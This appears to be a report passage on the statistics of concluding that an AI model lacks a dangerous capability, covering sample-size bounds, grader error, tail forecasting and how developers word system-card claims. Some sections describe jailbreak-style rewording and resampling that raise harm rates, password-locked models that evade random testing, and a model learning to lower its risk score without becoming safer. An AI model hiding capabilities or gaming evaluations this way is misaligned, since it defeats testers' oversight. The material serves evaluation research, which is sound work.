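*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026 workshop) treats a claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. Testers assume that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold. They reject that assumption only if the model succeeds so rarely that the result would be improbable at the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, 299 straight failures are enough to reject the assumption, because a model with a success rate of exactly 1% would produce them just under 5% of the time.

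Requiring no successes in 299 trials limits the risk of passing a dangerous model, but testers also need to know the test's power, the chance that a model below the threshold will pass. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (Chang, 2026) reports that a model with a true success rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing. A larger test that tolerates some successes has more power, as the table shows for a threshold of 1%.

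| True success rate | Chance of passing: 299 trials, no successes | Chance of passing: about 1,940 trials, up to 12 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 74% | Over 99% |

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues prefer to allow no product failures when tests are cheap and the test set is good. Testers have another reason to be strict about dangerous capabilities. If a model passes with twelve successes, one of the prompts that produced them may work every time.

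Testers should fix the permitted number of successes in advance. If they instead start a new count of 299 trials after each success, a model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 10% chance of passing on one of the first two counts, and it will eventually pass if they keep restarting. Testers can validly decide beforehand to allow one success, but excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000 then takes 4,742 trials instead of 2,995.

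Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a model lacked a capability had too little statistical power at the thresholds their policy claims implied.

### Stopping early

A sequential test lets testers check the evidence after every trial. The version Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use, the sequential probability ratio test, divides the probability of the results so far at an acceptable success rate by their probability at the threshold rate. If the acceptable rate is 0.5% and the threshold is 1%, each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, and each success halves it. Testers pass the model when the ratio reaches 16 and reject it when the ratio falls to 0.21, which keeps the chance of passing a model at the threshold to about 5% and the chance of rejecting one at the acceptable rate to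 about 20%.

A model that never succeeds passes this test after 551 trials. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% needs about 1,230 trials on average to reach a decision, 36% fewer than the 1,940 in the fixed test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

These savings are relative to a fixed test that allows some successes. Sequential testing cannot reduce the 299 straight failures needed to pass a model, because any procedure that required fewer would pass a model at the 1% threshold more than 5% of the time. It does let testers tolerate an occasional success without always running the full 1,940 trials.

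Another option is a bound that stays valid however often the testers check the results. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to decide when to stop sampling a model's answers. But its formula is designed to cover common events as well as rare ones, so it is very loose for a run of failures. After 520 straight failures, it gives an upper limit of 7.6%, compared with 0.57% from the exact formula. A method designed for rare events is a better choice for a tester who expects no successes.

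### The cost of a wrong release

The 5% risk of error is a convention, and it may be too high for a capability that could kill many people. Kaur derives the required evidence from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Releasing has the lower expected cost only if the odds that the model is dangerous are below 1/L. The testers' results must therefore multiply their earlier odds by no more than:

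required likelihood ratio = 1/(L × earlier odds)

Suppose a wrong release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the testers start with even odds that the model is dangerous. The results then have to reduce those odds by a factor of 100 before release is justified. If a dangerous model succeeds in 1% of trials (q₁ in the previous section) and an acceptable one in 0.5% (q₀), this takes 915 straight failures. It takes 9,204 if the rates are a tenth as high (0.1% and 0.05%), and 92,097 if they are a hundredth as high. At 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 straight failures lower the probability that the model is dangerous only from 50% to about 43%.

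The number of failures needed also depends on the starting probability that the model is dangerous. If testers start at 10%, the first of these tests needs 478 failures instead of 915. Starting that low could be reasonable if, for instance, a slightly weaker model failed the same tests by a wide margin. But developers have an incentive to choose a low starting probability because it reduces the testing required, so they should publish the probability and their reasons for choosing it.

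### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

Kaur also examined whether eight widely used test suites are large enough to support the claims people base on them. The table covers three designed to elicit harmful answers from a model. For each, it gives the bound after a run with no harmful answers, and how often a model with a given harm rate would produce such a run.

| Suite | Prompts | 95% upper bound | Chance of no harmful answers at a 1% rate | At a 0.1% rate |
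|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% |

All three suites are large enough to exclude a harm rate of 1% at 95% confidence, but far too small to exclude a rate of 0.1%. The largest suite in the audit, a version of SafetyBench with 2,100 questions, is also too small to exclude 0.1%. Kaur concludes that current suites are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

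Comparing two models' harm rates takes more prompts than bounding the rate of one. The eight suites had between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and Kaur estimates that reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

For the audit, Kaur assumed the same harm rates for every suite, based on published estimates, instead of measuring any model's rate, so the suites differ in these calculations only in size. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so two of the eight suites don't measure harmful answers.

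A harm rate also depends on the model's safeguards, so it is not a capability rate. If a released model gives no harmful answers to AdvBench, the 0.57% bound describes how often those safeguards fail on prompts of that kind.

### Prompts that share a template

Test writers often produce many prompts by changing the names or numbers in a few templates. If a model cannot handle one version, it will probably fail the others too, so ten versions provide less evidence than ten unrelated prompts. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

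design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. In one of Kaur's examples, ten prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1 give a design effect of 1.9. With 25 prompts per template, the design effect is 3.4, so the test is only as informative as one with about 29% as many independent prompts.

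In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured ρ on real tests as 0.74 for versions of the same school maths template but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository. A small model's maths scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time.

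A quick way to correct an upper bound is to divide the number of trials by the design effect. For 520 prompts with a design effect of 1.9, this leaves 274 effective trials and a bound of about 1.1%. Kaur cautions that the exact formula requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each template have its own success rate. With the same ρ, that model gives a bound of 0.82%, compared with 0.57% for independent prompts. Strong correlation raises the bound much more. With Qiu's correlation of 0.74, 100 failures from ten templates give a bound of about 15% instead of 3%.

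Testers can't estimate ρ from a negative result, because every trial has the same outcome. They have to use an estimate from another test, such as one with a positive control or an earlier model. Qiu did this for the programming tasks, using the results of ten other systems to predict how much a typical new system's score would vary. In most of the designs tested, the prediction was within 3% of the median result. But those systems succeeded on many tasks, and successes at a dangerous task may be rarer and more concentrated in a few templates.

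Repeating the same prompt has a similar effect. The earlier plan for 2,000 trials gave each language 60 trials in plain text, with four attempts at each of 15 combinations of phrasing and conversation type. A negative result gives a bound of 4.9% if all 60 trials are independent, but 18% if the four attempts at each combination always have the same outcome, because the test then amounts to only 15 trials. The true bound is somewhere in between. A whole adaptive campaign still counts as one trial.

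Developers can also report results per prompt without giving the rate per response. In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which Kaur cites, four of 328 prompts produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of them were judged more harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience.

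### Twenty languages at once

Suppose a tester runs 50 independent trials in each of 20 languages, and none of the 1,000 succeeds. Three different 95% bounds apply to this result.

| Bound | Calculation | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 1 − 0.05^(1/50) | The rate in any one language |
| 11.3% | 1 − 0.0025^(1/50) | The rates in all 20 languages, as 20 separate statements |
| 0.3% | 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) | The average rate across the 20 languages |

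The bound of 5.8% applies to a language chosen before the test. The bound of 11.3% comes from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of bounds, leaving 0.25% for each. A tester who publishes a separate bound for every language needs this correction to be 95% confident that all of them are correct, whatever pattern of successes and failures the test produces. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose this correction, and a less strict one called Simes, for tests of several capabilities at once.

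A developer does not need the correction if it claims only that *no* language has a rate above 5.8%, and does so only when all 20 languages produce no successes. If one language had a rate above 5.8%, it would have less than a 5% chance of producing no successes, and the chance that all 20 produce none can't be higher. Berger (1982), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved the general rule for products that have to meet several standards. The buyer's risk stays at the stated level if the inspector tests each standard separately and accepts the product only when it passes every test. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, applies the same principle to tests that continue until the evidence is strong enough.

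Requiring every language to pass makes an acceptable model more likely to fail. The US Food and Drug Administration describes the same trade-off for drug trials that must succeed on two or more measures. If a model's true rate is 0.1% in each language, far below the bound of 5.8%, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 trials. The developer would then have to give up the claim for all 20 languages or make a weaker one that it had specified in advance.

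The pooled bound of 0.3% is the easiest to misapply. It is an upper bound on the success rate of a user who picks one of the 20 languages at random. A model that succeeds 5.8% of the time in Telugu and never in the other 19 languages has an average rate of 0.29%, which is within the bound. But an attacker who knows about Telugu will succeed at 20 times the average rate, so a claim about misuse should rely on the bound for each language. Lowering that bound to 1% in all 20 languages would take 299 trials in each, or 5,980 in total.

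Testers could run fewer trials if a failure in one language were also evidence about another. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski show in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that the number of tests needed for a guarantee across several environments depends on how much the environments differ. The 20 bounds above assume no relationship between languages.

### Successes that the grader misses

If a grader catches 80% of successes, a model that succeeds in 1% of trials will appear to succeed in 0.8%. The exact formula therefore bounds the rate of successes the grader catches, and testers have to divide that bound by 0.8 to get a bound on the true success rate. For 520 trials, this raises the bound from 0.57% to 0.72%. Excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,744 trials instead of 2,995.

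The 80% detection rate is an estimate. If it comes from 50 known successes, of which the grader caught 40, the true rate could be as low as about 66%. Allowing for uncertainty in both the detection rate and the model's results, at 95% confidence overall, raises the bound for 520 trials to about 1.1%, almost twice the original figure. A grader that caught all of 20 known successes could still be missing 14%, so *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) carries the uncertainty into its final result even when the grader missed nothing in calibration.

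The standard correction for grader error can give false reassurance after a negative result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) presents it as:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of successes the grader catches, and specificity is the share of failures it marks as failures. If the reported rate is zero and specificity is 100%, the corrected rate is zero whether the grader catches 80% of successes or 8%. If specificity is 99%, the corrected rate is negative. When the grader can barely tell successes from failures, the correction's denominator is close to zero and, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, the correction becomes unstable. Testers should therefore correct the upper bound rather than the estimate of zero.

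A report of no successes may also come from a fault in the software around the grader. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The grading model often described such problems in its notes, but the company had not connected its grades to the final check, which looked only for crashes and a few fixed errors. The exact formula would have given a reassuring bound of 3% for those 100 passes. A positive control would expose this kind of fault.

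Grading each answer several times helps less than it might seem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same answer by one model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Using different models only partly solves this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine graders from seven model families was worth about two independent graders.

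Having a human regrade a random sample is better, but the sample has to be large. Suppose the grader marks 3,000 answers as failures, and an expert rereads 300 of them and finds no missed successes. If the 3,000 answers contained 28 missed successes, the expert's sample would have about a 5% chance of including none of them (0.9²⁸). The check therefore cannot rule out a success rate of nearly 1%, so it cannot by itself support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Measuring the grader on known successes usually gives a tighter bound for the same effort, if those successes resemble the answers the tested model would give.

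Grader error and shared templates both raise the bound, and their effects multiply. Three thousand independent failures with a perfect grader give a bound of 0.1%. If the prompts come from 300 templates with ten versions each and a ρ of 0.1, the bound rises to 0.14%. If the grader also catches only 80% of successes, it rises to about 0.18%. To bring it back to 0.1%, the testers would need about 5,400 failures from 540 templates.

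## Reasoning about inputs that were never tried

When a model fails on every sampled prompt, the tester can bound only its *average* success rate over the collection the prompts were drawn from. After 520 failures, for instance, the bound is 0.57%. A model that always succeeds on one prompt in 200 and never on the others averages 0.5%, which is within that bound. A claim that the model lacks the capability also covers the most effective prompt in the collection, as well as prompts outside it, about which the bound gives no information.

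### The linking assumption

Kaur argues that a clean result on one set of prompts places no limit on a model's success rate on another. Suppose a model can do a dangerous task only in a language that makes up one test prompt in a million. The test will almost certainly produce no successes, yet a user who writes only in that language will succeed every time. The test results are the same whether or not such a language exists, so the tester has to add an assumption that links the test prompts to the prompts people will use.

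One possible assumption is that no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in use as in the test. The success rate in use is then at most c times the rate in the test. If c is 10, a bound of 0.57% on the test rate becomes a bound of 5.7% on the rate in use. For a user who writes only in a language that made up one in 1,000 test prompts, c is 1,000, and the bound is useless because it exceeds 100%.

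The assumption can instead be about the model, for example that its success rate in Telugu is at most five times its rate in English. Testers can check this on harmless tasks, but the limit may not hold for a capability that has been unlearned, because unlearning often removes much more access in one language than in others.

Kaur also compared two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The average similarity was about 0.18 within the test sets and 0.06 between the test sets and the queries. The test prompts therefore don't represent ordinary use, but their designers meant them to resemble attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, so outside researchers have little basis for estimating c for attackers.

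### Twenty languages are a sample of twenty

For a claim about untested languages, the sample size is the number of languages tested, so 50,000 prompts in 20 languages give a sample of 20. Suppose a tester drew those 20 languages at random from a long list and found that none gives access to the capability. The exact 95% upper confidence bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), so up to about 14% of the languages on the list could still give access. More prompts in the same 20 languages would not lower that bound.

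A shorter list helps only a little. If it contains 100 languages, as many as 12 of the 80 untested ones could still give access. Lowering the limit to 1% on a long list would take 299 clean languages, more than the 174 combinations of language and script in Skow and colleagues' study. These figures also assume that the test always detects the capability in a language that gives access. If it misses one such language in five, the 14% limit rises to about 17%.

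Testers usually choose languages with many speakers and available graders rather than drawing them at random, so the 14% has no statistical basis. The capability may be harder to elicit in the untested languages, because the model reads them poorly, or easier, because the developer did less safety training or unlearning in them.

A better approach starts from a list of languages that pass a reading check. The tester could pick ten that likely attackers use and draw ten more at random from the rest. If the random ten are clean, up to 26% of the remaining languages could still give access, which is a weak bound but one with a statistical basis.

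Ciphers are harder to sample because there is no complete list of them. A user can invent a new one or apply one on top of another. Testers can write a program that generates random ciphers of a certain type and sample from its output, but the resulting bound covers only ciphers of that type.

### A user with as many attempts as the tester

If the true success rate equals the 95% upper bound, there is a 5% chance that all of the tester's trials fail. A user who makes the same number of attempts would therefore have a 95% chance of at least one success.

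The true rate may be much lower than the bound. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that, for a tester with no earlier opinion about a program's reliability, a program that has run for some period without failing has an even chance of failing within another period of the same length. Similarly, a user who makes as many attempts as the tester has about a 50% chance of eliciting the capability, which is still far too high if the capability is dangerous.

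To keep a user's chance of success below 5%, the tester needs about 58 times as many failed trials as the user has attempts. The earlier cyberattack claim allowed 200 attempts, so it needed about 12,000 failures per channel. The 5% applies to each user separately, so if 1,000 people each have a 5% chance, about 50 of them will succeed.

All these figures rest on the assumption that users choose prompts the same way the tester does. A determined user looks for prompts that work better, and a small change in wording can make a harmful answer much more likely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get past any safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the small model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer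 to the original wording. With one of the rewrites, the chance was 19%. A user who found that rewrite would need about five attempts on average, instead of about a million.

Repeating a request also helps. When Angell and colleagues took only Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer to each of 313 requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they took 10,000 random answers per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. These experiments measured safeguards, so the effects may be smaller for a capability that the model barely has.

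### Forecasting from the most promising prompts

Testers can learn more from a run of failures if they measure how close each prompt came to succeeding. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to predict what will happen when a model receives far more prompts than the testers tried. They work with each prompt's elicitation probability, p, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A prompt that fails once may still have a p of one in a million. The method has four steps:

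1. Measure p for every prompt in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts, such as the top one in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three shapes as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is close to a straight line on such a plot.

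Suppose the top prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the top prompt in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. On a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Here it halves each time, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the top prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the top prompt in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts in which the best one works once in 10,000 tries can therefore lead to a forecast that 100,000 prompts will include one that works once in ten tries.

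Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude that its developer had trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, the researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% in the comparison they highlight, which used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

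The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the tenfold range must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which researchers can calculate directly from the probabilities the model gives to each token. But a model can express the same information in many other ways. To account for all of them, testers have to sample full answers, and they need many samples when harmful answers are rare.

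Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They change the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the change. If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer in the estimate. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the weights and a reliable grader.

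They then used 30% of their 7,725 rewritten requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. But the random split put rewrites of almost every original request in both parts, so this was an easier test than predicting the risk of new requests.

### When the sample lacks a kind of prompt

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. Their forecast can therefore cover a user who draws many more prompts from the same source, but not one who changes language or revises each prompt after seeing the reply.

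Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that a forecast can be too low when the sample misses a rare kind of prompt. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts had been optimised by an automated search to extract it. A sample of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a set of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the small sample usually described only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast was too low. A forecast would also be too low if the model could succeed in a language that was never tested.

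When Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line only to the mildest family of prompts and tested it on the others, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also proved that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures and still differ by any amount in their highest scores, if the number of later prompts is large enough. So a tester can't conclude that the forecast is safe just because the test prompts closely resemble real ones overall.

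The problem also appeared with real user prompts that a filter had marked as toxic. The researchers forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its riskiest prompts follow the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. However, the training data included the rare kind of prompt, and an attacker may use a kind the developer has never seen. Schwarzer and Niekum also caution that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

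Better estimates of tiny probabilities do not solve this problem either. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with failures that have a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but notes that jailbreaks can make them much more common in use.

### Counting what has appeared once

Software testers have a similar problem. They often use a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program and watches for faults. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a certification scheme for medical devices that relied on fuzzing but did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much remaining risk was acceptable. Individual security researchers made those decisions from experience.

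Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, proposes borrowing methods from ecology. A biologist who catches insects in a forest will miss some species, but the number of species caught only once gives an idea of how much is missing. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next insect belongs to a new species is:

f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and n is the number of insects caught. In software, each input corresponds to an insect, and the program's behaviour on that input corresponds to the insect's species.

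Suppose a tester runs 1,000 random prompts for a hacking task and none succeeds. The tester sorts the failed attempts by the approach the model took and finds 40 approaches, 12 of which appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next prompt produces a new approach is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. This estimate comes from setting aside each attempt in turn and checking whether its approach appears among the other 999. For the 12 attempts whose approach appeared only once, it does not.

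If the tester counts a successful attempt as a new kind of behaviour, 1.2% is also an upper estimate of the chance that the next prompt succeeds. For the same 1,000 failures, the exact formula gives a smaller upper limit, 0.3%, with a stated confidence level. The Good-Turing estimate would fall to zero if every approach seen so far had appeared at least twice, even though a new one could still appear.

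The estimate is more useful for deciding whether further testing is likely to find anything new. A related formula, f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of approaches seen twice, gives an estimate of about 12 unseen approaches. Another 1,000 prompts would lower the chance of a new approach from 1.2% to about 0.4%.

Böhme tested these methods on six security-critical programs, fuzzing them for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate, even though the fuzzer used earlier results to choose later inputs. But they apply only to behaviour that the fuzzer's inputs can trigger. If a prompt generator writes only in English, its rare results give no information about what the model would do in Telugu.

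Böhme quotes an older objection to any such extrapolation, from the computer scientist John Rushby. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes gradually between them, but a program may behave completely differently on the next input. It may even contain a branch that almost no input reaches. Böhme replies that the ecological methods do not assume gradual change, and that typical programs are not like this extreme example.

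That is a reasonable answer for accidental faults but a weaker one for deliberate misuse. A password-locked model is built much like Rushby's worst case, and random prompts will almost never contain the password. Böhme also notes that some programs do nothing interesting unless the input starts with a certain code. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't cover a user who knows the code or searches for it, because that user's prompts come from a different distribution.

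### Limits from reliability engineering

Engineers who certify aircraft software often have to show that it will fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated in 1993 how long it would take to demonstrate such a rate by testing. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

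Another approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied this to six experimental programs. They projected that the last fault engineers had to remove would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

They found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million. Testing a language model with short questions is closer to this case, because testers can run many copies in parallel. Long tasks, however, are expensive to test in large numbers. Excluding a success rate of one in a million takes about 3 million failed trials. AISI's long cybersecurity runs cost about $10 each, so at that rate the trials would cost $30 million. Excluding a rate of one in a billion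 would cost $30 billion.

A tester can claim more than the trials show by starting with a strong belief that the system is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. If engineers want an even chance that the system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000, they must essentially believe that it meets this goal before they start testing.

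A record of past successes supports such a belief less than developers might hope. If a method has succeeded n times without failing, and the tester started with no opinion about its reliability, Littlewood and Strigini give (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the expected chance that it will work next time. If a developer's last eight claims of absence have all held up, the formula gives a 90% chance that the ninth will too. It assumes that the new case resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when each model is more capable than the last.

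Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that faster computers had made much longer tests practical. The main doubt could then be whether the test software and the judgement of each result were trustworthy, much as grader errors can outweigh the benefit of more prompts. They also corrected readers who thought their earlier paper had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. In their view, the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

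Testing alone cannot demonstrate very low rates even when users search on purpose, because searching can only make success more likely than in ordinary use. Favourable test figures do not apply to such users. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability in one environment does not predict its reliability in another, and that test inputs must represent the environment in which people will use the program. A person who wants to misuse a model looks for a prompt that works, unlike a pilot, who does not look for inputs that make the flight software fail.

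## What developers and government testers do and report

Developers publish the results of their dangerous-capability tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, or in separate risk reports. They usually conclude that the model is above or below a threshold in their own safety framework. None of the conclusions quoted below includes a success rate or an upper bound.

### How developers word their conclusions

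In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it is "treating" three models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It also concludes that none of them reaches its High threshold for AI self-improvement, roughly the ability to speed up AI research. A developer can treat a model as High without showing that it is, so only the conclusion about self-improvement is a claim that a capability is absent.

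Meta uses the phrase "moderate or lower" both for a model's capabilities and for the risk that remains after safeguards, so a reader has to check whether the model lacks an ability or has it behind a safeguard. In July, Meta (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.1 reached the company's "high risk" threshold before safeguards. Meta rated the model's *capabilities* for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, as "moderate or lower", and used the same words for the *risk* that remained in every domain once safeguards were in place. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, on an earlier model, concludes that releasing it in the Meta AI app presented "acceptable levels of residual risks". A model with very dangerous capabilities could meet that standard if its safeguards were good enough.

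Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a test of the model's ability to run online influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored in the range associated with the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result "inconclusive" because the test had become too easy to separate strong models and the people being influenced were simulated.

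| Developer and model | Subject | Wording | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | "treating" as High | A precaution |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | AI self-improvement | "None of them reach our High threshold" | Absence of a capability |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Loss of control | "moderate or lower" | Limited capability |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | All domains, with safeguards | "moderate or lower" | Remaining risk |
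| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Novel weapons | "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | Absence of a capability |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Influence campaigns | "inconclusive" | No finding |

Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automating AI research and for novel weapons in its August 2026 Risk Report, so "below the threshold" may mean different things in different Anthropic documents. Google DeepMind has revised its framework several times since May 2024. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) follows the third version, which covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misaligned models.

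*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* adds Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger an assessment when a risk becomes significant but before it reaches a critical level. A model can therefore be below the critical level and still need safeguards. One of the tracked levels covers stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind had argued in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model lacked both abilities.

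### Tracing one conclusion back to its data

Anthropic gives enough detail for readers to trace its claim about novel weapons back to the tests. A model crosses the CB-2 threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists now needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The table shows what Anthropic reports in the card's chapter on chemical and biological tests.

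| Feature | Tests of Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Languages | Not reported |
| Encodings | Not reported |
| Modalities | Text, plus images in one virology test |
| Turns and tools | Long sessions with web search and research tools; some tasks with programming tools and a GPU |
| Version without refusals | An earlier snapshot, used in the exercises with people and some automated tests |
| Fine-tuning to bring out the capability | Not reported |
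| Number of trials | Eight attempts per condition in the tests most relevant to CB-2; small panels of experts |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals for two tests, the spread of scores for others, none for the overall judgement |
| Positive controls | Not reported, though some tests include human scores for comparison |
| Conclusion | "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" |

Anthropic ran two automated tests for CB-2 with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model receives RNA sequences with scores from an unnamed experiment, and must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Fifty-seven people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology had done the same task, in two to three hours each. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use and a million tokens per attempt. Its prediction score was above the 90th percentile of the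 human participants, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human.

In the other test, the model predicts which altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell will assemble correctly. Using reasoning alone, Mythos 5.1 exceeded Anthropic's benchmark for notable capability, which was the performance of a simple application of a specialised protein model.

Anthropic applies its benchmarks to the average over the attempts. The best attempt matters more for a claim that a capability is absent, at least if the user can tell which attempt is best. In prediction, the best attempt had already passed the higher benchmark, which is the top human's score.

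Anthropic describes these skills as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences. Failing the tests would have helped rule out CB-2, but Mythos 5.1 passed, so the conclusion that it falls short of that threshold depends on the exercises with people rather than on either test.

In one exercise, experts used the model to develop catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. No expert gave a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, the score for help no better than textbooks or a simple web search.

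The chemists may have disagreed because they asked different questions or asked them in different ways, which is a reason to use more chemists. None of the three gave a 4, but if each chemist's work counts as one campaign, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of similar chemists who would give one is 63% (1 − 0.05^(1/3)).

Another exercise paired five biologists with experts on language models for 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

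Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely made up for their missing expertise. This is evidence that the model can replace some specialists. The specialists in the comparison had PhDs but were not among the few world-leading experts that CB-2 is about, so the result does not show how far the model is from the threshold.

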